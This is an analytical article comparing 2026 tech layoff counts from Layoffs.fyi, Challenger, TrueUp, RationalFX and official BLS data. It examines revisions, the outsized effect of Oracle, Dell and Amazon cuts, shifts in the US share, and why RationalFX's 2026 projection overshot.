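The lists can differ on whether layoffs went up. By 2 September 2026, Layoffs.fyi had counted 123,305 layoffs for the year, 699 more than in all of 2025. TrueUp, the job portal that RationalFX uses as a source, had counted 196,349 by 23 October, according to TechRepublic (2026). CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) gives TrueUp's count for 2025 as roughly 246,000, so the 2026 count was still 20% lower.

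Using a single list removes most of this problem, but the list also changes. The startup founder Roger Lee has run Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* since 2020. He updates it constantly and asks readers to report missing layoffs. In April 2026, he had had a year to complete the figures for early 2025 but only a few days for those for early 2026.

### The two quarterly series

The longest comparison comes from the Layoffs.fyi figures, which TechRadar published in April, and a monthly tally of job cuts announced by US-based employers, published by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Challenger is an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs.

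| First quarter | Layoffs.fyi, worldwide | Challenger count, US-based tech employers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 167,674 | 102,391 |
| 2024 | 57,269 | 42,442 |
| 2025 | 29,845 | 37,097 |
| 2026 | 70,474 | 52,050 |
| Change, 2025 to 2026 | +136% | +40% |
| Change, 2024 to 2026 | +23% | +23% |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) gives the figures for 2023, 2025 and 2026 in the last column, and the firm's *Job Cuts Jump in March 2024 to Highest Total Since January 2023* (2024) gives the one for 2024.

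Tech layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 were high by recent standards but much lower than in the first quarter of 2023. Layoffs.fyi's total was 42% of its total for that earlier quarter, and the Challenger count was 51%.

The rise since 2025 is large partly because the start of that year was quiet. Tech companies often cut jobs in January or February. Semjonova (2026), in *Tech Layoffs on Track to Hit 1M Since 2022*, explains that when the software company Salesforce cuts jobs just after settling its annual budget, it lowers its costs for nearly the whole new financial year. On Layoffs.fyi, the first quarter accounted for 63% of the year's layoffs in 2023 and 37% in 2024, but only 24% in 2025. A comparison with 2024 is therefore probably fairer, and it gives less support to the claim of a surge.

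### What Layoffs.fyi changed afterwards

By early May, Layoffs.fyi had raised its total for the first quarter of 2026 to about 81,700 layoffs, roughly 11,200 more than TechRadar had reported. The revised total is 174% higher than in the same quarter of 2025 and 43% higher than in the same quarter of 2024.

Dell almost certainly accounts for the increase. NerdWallet listed Dell's 10% reduction under 16 March, and Free Press Journal's September summary of the Layoffs.fyi data puts Dell's layoffs at 11,000. That disputed figure mostly reflects a fall in headcount during 2025.

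Adding Dell to 2026 alone makes the comparison unfair, because its staff also shrank by about 13,000 in the financial year that ended in early 2024 and by about 12,000 in the next. If Layoffs.fyi left out both falls, adding them would reduce the rise to 95% since 2025 and 16% since 2024.

Layoffs.fyi seems to have revised its totals for earlier years very little. Semjonova's article, from early April, gives 152,922 layoffs for 2024 and 124,201 for 2025. Later that month, NerdWallet reported the same total for 2024 but 122,549 for 2025, and by September the 2025 figure was 122,606. Even if the whole reduction of about 1,650 came from the first quarter of 2025, that quarter's total would still be about 28,200, and the rise to the first quarter of 2026 would be 150% instead of 136%.

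The number of companies listed for 2025 grew from 257 to 278 between April and September, while the number of layoffs rose by only 57. Lee probably added some companies without a layoff count, or lowered the counts for others.

Oracle's entry also changed, and by September it was close to 21,000, the fall in headcount shown in Oracle's annual report. Moon (2026), in *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*, reported that fall on 23 June, so Layoffs.fyi can't have taken its April figure from the annual report. Neither TechRadar nor Semjonova gives the April entry, but it was probably 30,000, the top of TD Cowen's estimate. TrueUp used 30,000, according to CFO Brew.

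Lowering Oracle's figure from 30,000 to 21,000 would reduce the revised total to about 72,700. That would be close to the original total, but only because a debatable addition for Dell roughly offset the reduction for Oracle.

### Does the rise depend on one company?

If Layoffs.fyi had 30,000 layoffs entered for Oracle in April, the rest of its list came to 40,474. That is 29% below the full total for early 2024 and 36% above the full total for early 2025. This calculation depends only on the number Layoffs.fyi had entered for Oracle, not on how many people Oracle really laid off.

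Removing the largest layoff only from the 2026 quarter biases the comparison, because the earlier quarters had large layoffs too. The largest that Cohen (2025), a RationalFX analyst, dates to early 2024 was at SAP, the German software company. Estimates ranged from 9,000 to 10,000 jobs, and RationalFX used 9,500. The largest he lists for early 2025 was at Meta, which cut about 3,600 employees, roughly 5% of its staff, and described them as low performers.

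The table shows the Layoffs.fyi comparison under each treatment. It uses RationalFX's figures for SAP and Meta, which may differ slightly from those in Layoffs.fyi.

| Version of the count | Q1 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Since 2024 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in April 2026 | 57,269 | 29,845 | 70,474 | +23% | +136% |
| Oracle lowered to 21,000 | 57,269 | 29,845 | 61,474 | +7% | +106% |
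| Dell added in 2026 only | 57,269 | 29,845 | 81,474 | +42% | +173% |
| Dell added in all three years | 70,269 | 41,845 | 81,474 | +16% | +95% |
| Oracle removed from 2026 only | 57,269 | 29,845 | 40,474 | −29% | +36% |
| Largest layoff removed from each quarter | 47,769 | 26,245 | 40,474 | −15% | +54% |

Every version of the comparison shows more layoffs in 2026 than in 2025. The comparison with 2024 is much less certain, because the 2026 total is higher with Oracle included but lower without it. Without Oracle, 2026 would still be higher only if Layoffs.fyi's April entry for the company had been below about 22,700. An error in the SAP figure matters less, since SAP's cuts would have to be nearly 17,000 to make the two quarters equal.

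Most of the increase since the first quarter of 2025 came from Oracle and from Amazon's 16,000 layoffs. Without those two companies, Layoffs.fyi's total for the first quarter of 2026 is 24,474. Without Meta and Microsoft, which made the two largest cuts on Cohen's list for early 2025, that year's first-quarter total is 23,965. His list stops at the end of January 2025, so it may miss a cut larger than Microsoft's, which was about 2,280 jobs.

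Semjonova estimates that 80 companies had layoffs in the first quarter of 2026, with an average of almost 900 layoffs each. Layoffs.fyi listed 551 companies in 2024, or about 138 per quarter, with an average of 278 layoffs each. Layoffs in early 2026 were larger than in 2024 but spread across fewer employers, at least among those the tracker had found by April.

### Why the Challenger count rose less

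The Challenger count rose by only 40% over the year, mainly because it left out most or all of Oracle's layoffs. Challenger published its report on 2 April, two days after Oracle's emails, and noted that the company had released no total. Dell made up most of the 18,720 tech cuts that Challenger counted for March, so that figure could not have included 20,000 or more at Oracle. Adding RationalFX's figure of 25,254 for Oracle would have brought the quarter's total to 77,304 and the rise over the year to 108%.

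In early April, Layoffs.fyi therefore counted Oracle but not Dell, while Challenger did the reverse. With Dell in place of Oracle, the Layoffs.fyi total would have been 51,474, only 576 below the Challenger count. The match is partly luck, because Layoffs.fyi covers the whole world and Challenger covers only employers based in the United States.

The two counts differ more for early 2025. Challenger counted 37,097 tech cuts that quarter, 7,252 more than Layoffs.fyi found worldwide. Challenger's definition is broader in some ways. Announced cuts can include unfilled or planned positions, and some may never happen (CME Group, 2026). Challenger also includes some workers who take early retirement.

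Challenger's figure for March 2025, 15,055 tech cuts, may include the fall of about 12,000 in Dell's headcount shown in its annual report that year, since it is large enough. If it does, both quarters in the 40% comparison include Dell. If it doesn't, removing Dell's 11,000 from 2026 reduces the rise to 11%.

Without Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January, Challenger's technology total for the quarter is 36,050, slightly less than the full total for the same quarter of 2025. Challenger must have counted Amazon's cuts under technology, because no other category that Amazon would plausibly belong to had as many as 16,000 cuts that month. Technology had 22,291, which is the quarter's total minus the February and March figures.

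The definition of the industry has a smaller effect. Challenger lists electronics, telecommunications and financial technology separately from technology. Including them gives 57,401 cuts in early 2026, up 30% from 44,283 a year earlier.

Even the smaller rise sets technology apart from most of the economy. Job cuts in all industries fell by 56%, from 497,052 to 217,362, but the 2025 figure included 279,445 government cuts, most of them federal. Excluding government and technology, announced cuts fell by about 10%. Some other industries also got worse, with cuts rising eightfold in transportation and roughly doubling in healthcare.

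The gap with 2025 widened after the quarter ended. Challenger counted 33,361 tech cuts in April and 38,242 in May. According to Quartz (2026), that brought the total for the first five months to 123,653, 66% more than in the same period of 2025.

### What official US figures show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish a separate layoff figure for tech. Its monthly survey of employers, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, has a category called "information", which covers software publishing, data processing and web search, but also film, broadcasting and telecoms. Chipmakers, most online retailers and IT consultancies belong to other categories.

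The survey counts only jobs in the United States, and it counts layoffs when people leave, not when a company announces cuts. The headquarters rule therefore does not distort its figures.

Employers in the information sector laid off or dismissed 66,000 people in March 2026, up 83% from 36,000 a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Layoffs rose from 1.3% of the sector's employment to 2.4%, the largest increase of any sector in an analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed.

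January and February were also high, at 50,000 and 53,000, bringing the quarter's total to 169,000. That is more than twice RationalFX's worldwide total, even though the survey covers one country and only part of the industry. The difference comes partly from film crews and telecoms workers, and partly from unannounced small layoffs and individual dismissals, which trackers miss.

A comparison with 2024 is rougher, because the 2024 figures are not seasonally adjusted, while the 169,000 is, and the bureau revises its data every year. FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 22,000 in January 2024, 22,000 in February and 36,000 in March, a total of 80,000.

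Unadjusted rates for 2026 are available for January and February. YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate* (2026) gives 2.5% for January and 2.0% for February, compared with 1.1% in February 2025. The bureau's levels and rates imply that the sector employs about 2.8 million people, so the 2026 rates correspond to roughly 126,000 layoffs in two months, compared with 44,000 in the same months of 2024. Revisions alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the official data show a much clearer rise since 2024 than Layoffs.fyi does.

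Oracle and Amazon probably account for little of the rise, because most of the workers they laid off in the United States would still have been on the payroll when the quarter ended. The survey is therefore the best evidence that layoffs rose at other employers too, although it can't show how many of them were technology companies.

The monthly figures are uncertain because they come from a sample survey. The rate rose by 0.5 percentage points between February and March, less than the 0.7 points that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026) gives as the smallest statistically significant change. The rise of 1.1 points since March 2025 is above that threshold, though the bureau calculated it for month-to-month changes.

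Employment at information companies fell by 6,000 in both March 2025 and March 2026, even though layoffs were higher in 2026. In March 2025, the companies hired 77,000 people and lost 83,000 through layoffs, resignations and other departures. In March 2026, they hired 95,000 and lost 101,000. The net loss stayed the same because hiring had risen and fewer people were resigning.

Layoffs also fell from their peak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region* (2026) shows 54,000 layoffs in June, when some of the Oracle and Amazon jobs ended, then 38,000 in July and 46,000 in September. The September figure was still 21% higher than a year earlier.

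By mid-May 2026, employers had laid off more than 4,000 workers in Washington state's information sector, according to state filings described by OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster. That was ahead of both 2025 and 2024, and layoffs at Amazon, Oracle and Meta were among the main causes.

### How the US share changed

In RationalFX's annual totals, American companies account for a growing share of tech layoffs. Cohen gives the 2024 figures and Mzekandaba gives the 2025 figures. The last column excludes the company with the most layoffs in each period: Dell (18,500) in 2024, Intel (33,900) in 2025 and Oracle (25,254) in early 2026.

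| Period | US companies | Other companies | US share | US share without the largest company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 157,950 | 123,041 | 56% | 53% |
| 2025 | 170,630 | 74,221 | 70% | 65% |
| Q1 2026 | 59,510 | 19,047 | 76% | 64% |

The US share of layoffs rose between 2024 and 2025 mainly because layoffs elsewhere fell. American companies cut 8% more jobs than the year before, while companies based in other countries cut 40% fewer. If the American total had not changed, the US share would still have risen to 68%.

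The further rise in early 2026 came from Oracle. Without the largest company in each period, the share is almost the same in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Companies based outside the United States laid off 19,047 people in the quarter, close to their quarterly average of about 18,600 in 2025.

All these shares count layoffs in the country where the company has its headquarters, so they don't show that layoffs moved to the United States. A few employers also dominate the totals for other countries. Germany's total fell from almost 20,000 in all of 2024, of which the engineering group Siemens, the chipmaker Infineon and SAP accounted for 15,900, to 200 in the first quarter of 2026.

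India had 19,049 layoffs in 2025, including 12,000 at the IT services company TCS, and 1,620 in early 2026. Ireland had 11,500 in 2025, including 11,000 at the consultancy Accenture, which has its legal headquarters in Dublin. Australia's second place in early 2026 is no more likely to last than India's and Ireland's 2025 rankings were.

The share of layoffs that RationalFX links to AI follows a similar pattern. It rose from 29% (69,840 layoffs) in 2025 to 48% in early 2026, but without Oracle the 2026 share is 23%.

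The closest RationalFX figure to a count for the first quarter of 2025 is Cohen's total of 11,299 layoffs by 30 January. About a year later, the edition reported by TechNode Global (2026) listed 30,700, nearly three times as many. Without Meta's 3,600 in 2025 and Amazon's 16,000 in 2026, the total rose 91%, from 7,699 to 14,700. The 2026 edition covers several more days, but that can't explain so large a rise, so RationalFX probably recorded more layoffs in early 2026 than in the same period of 2025, even without those two layoffs.

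Another weakness of comparing the quarter with RationalFX's annual totals is that its quarterly figure was probably less complete than the annual ones, which it compiled after the year had ended. Its total for 2025 was within 1% of TrueUp's. For January to March 2026, however, the monthly figures in CFO Brew imply that TrueUp had counted about 101,000 layoffs by the middle of May, 29% more than RationalFX. Part of that gap comes from Oracle, where TrueUp counted 30,000 layoffs.

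### Did the projection for 2026 hold up?

By autumn, every available tally was well below the pace needed to reach the 318,592 layoffs RationalFX had projected for 2026 in the release carried by IT Edge News.

| List | Date | Layoffs so far in 2026 | Full-year total at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationalFX | 9 March | 45,363 | 243,000 |
| RationalFX | 1 April | 78,557 | 318,592 |
| TradingPlatforms | 8 August | 163,427 | 271,000 |
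| Layoffs.fyi | 2 September | 123,305 | 184,000 |
| TrueUp | 23 October | 196,349 | 242,000 |

The March figure comes from the edition summarised by The Manila Times, and the August one from IANS. Layoffs.fyi is a poor test of the projection, because it usually finds far fewer layoffs than RationalFX. TradingPlatforms and TrueUp are better tests, because TradingPlatforms' total in April and TrueUp's total for 2025 were almost the same as RationalFX's.

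At RationalFX's projected pace, there would have been about 192,000 layoffs by 8 August and 258,000 by 23 October. TradingPlatforms' count was 15% below the first figure, and TrueUp's was 24% below the second. To reach RationalFX's projected total of 318,592 by the end of the year, TrueUp would have to count more than 122,000 further layoffs in ten weeks, which is more than it counted in the whole first quarter.

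The projection was too high mainly because it counted Oracle's 25,254 layoffs as if the company would cut that many jobs every 90 days. This added about 102,000 to the projected annual total. Three weeks earlier, the same calculation gave 243,000, close to TrueUp's pace in October.

The pace also slowed after March. TrueUp's figures imply about 1,120 layoffs a day in the first quarter and about 460 a day from April to 23 October. TradingPlatforms described June and July as unusually quiet, according to IT Edge News. It had forecast 300,000 layoffs for the year in an April release reported by IANS, but by August it was comparing the year with the previous total of 246,000 instead.

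Late announcements could still raise the total considerably. RationalFX had counted about 184,000 layoffs by 21 October 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), and about 61,000 more by the end of the year. If TrueUp's total grew by the same proportion, 2026 would end at about 261,000 layoffs, 6% more than TrueUp's total for 2025 and 18% less than RationalFX projected.
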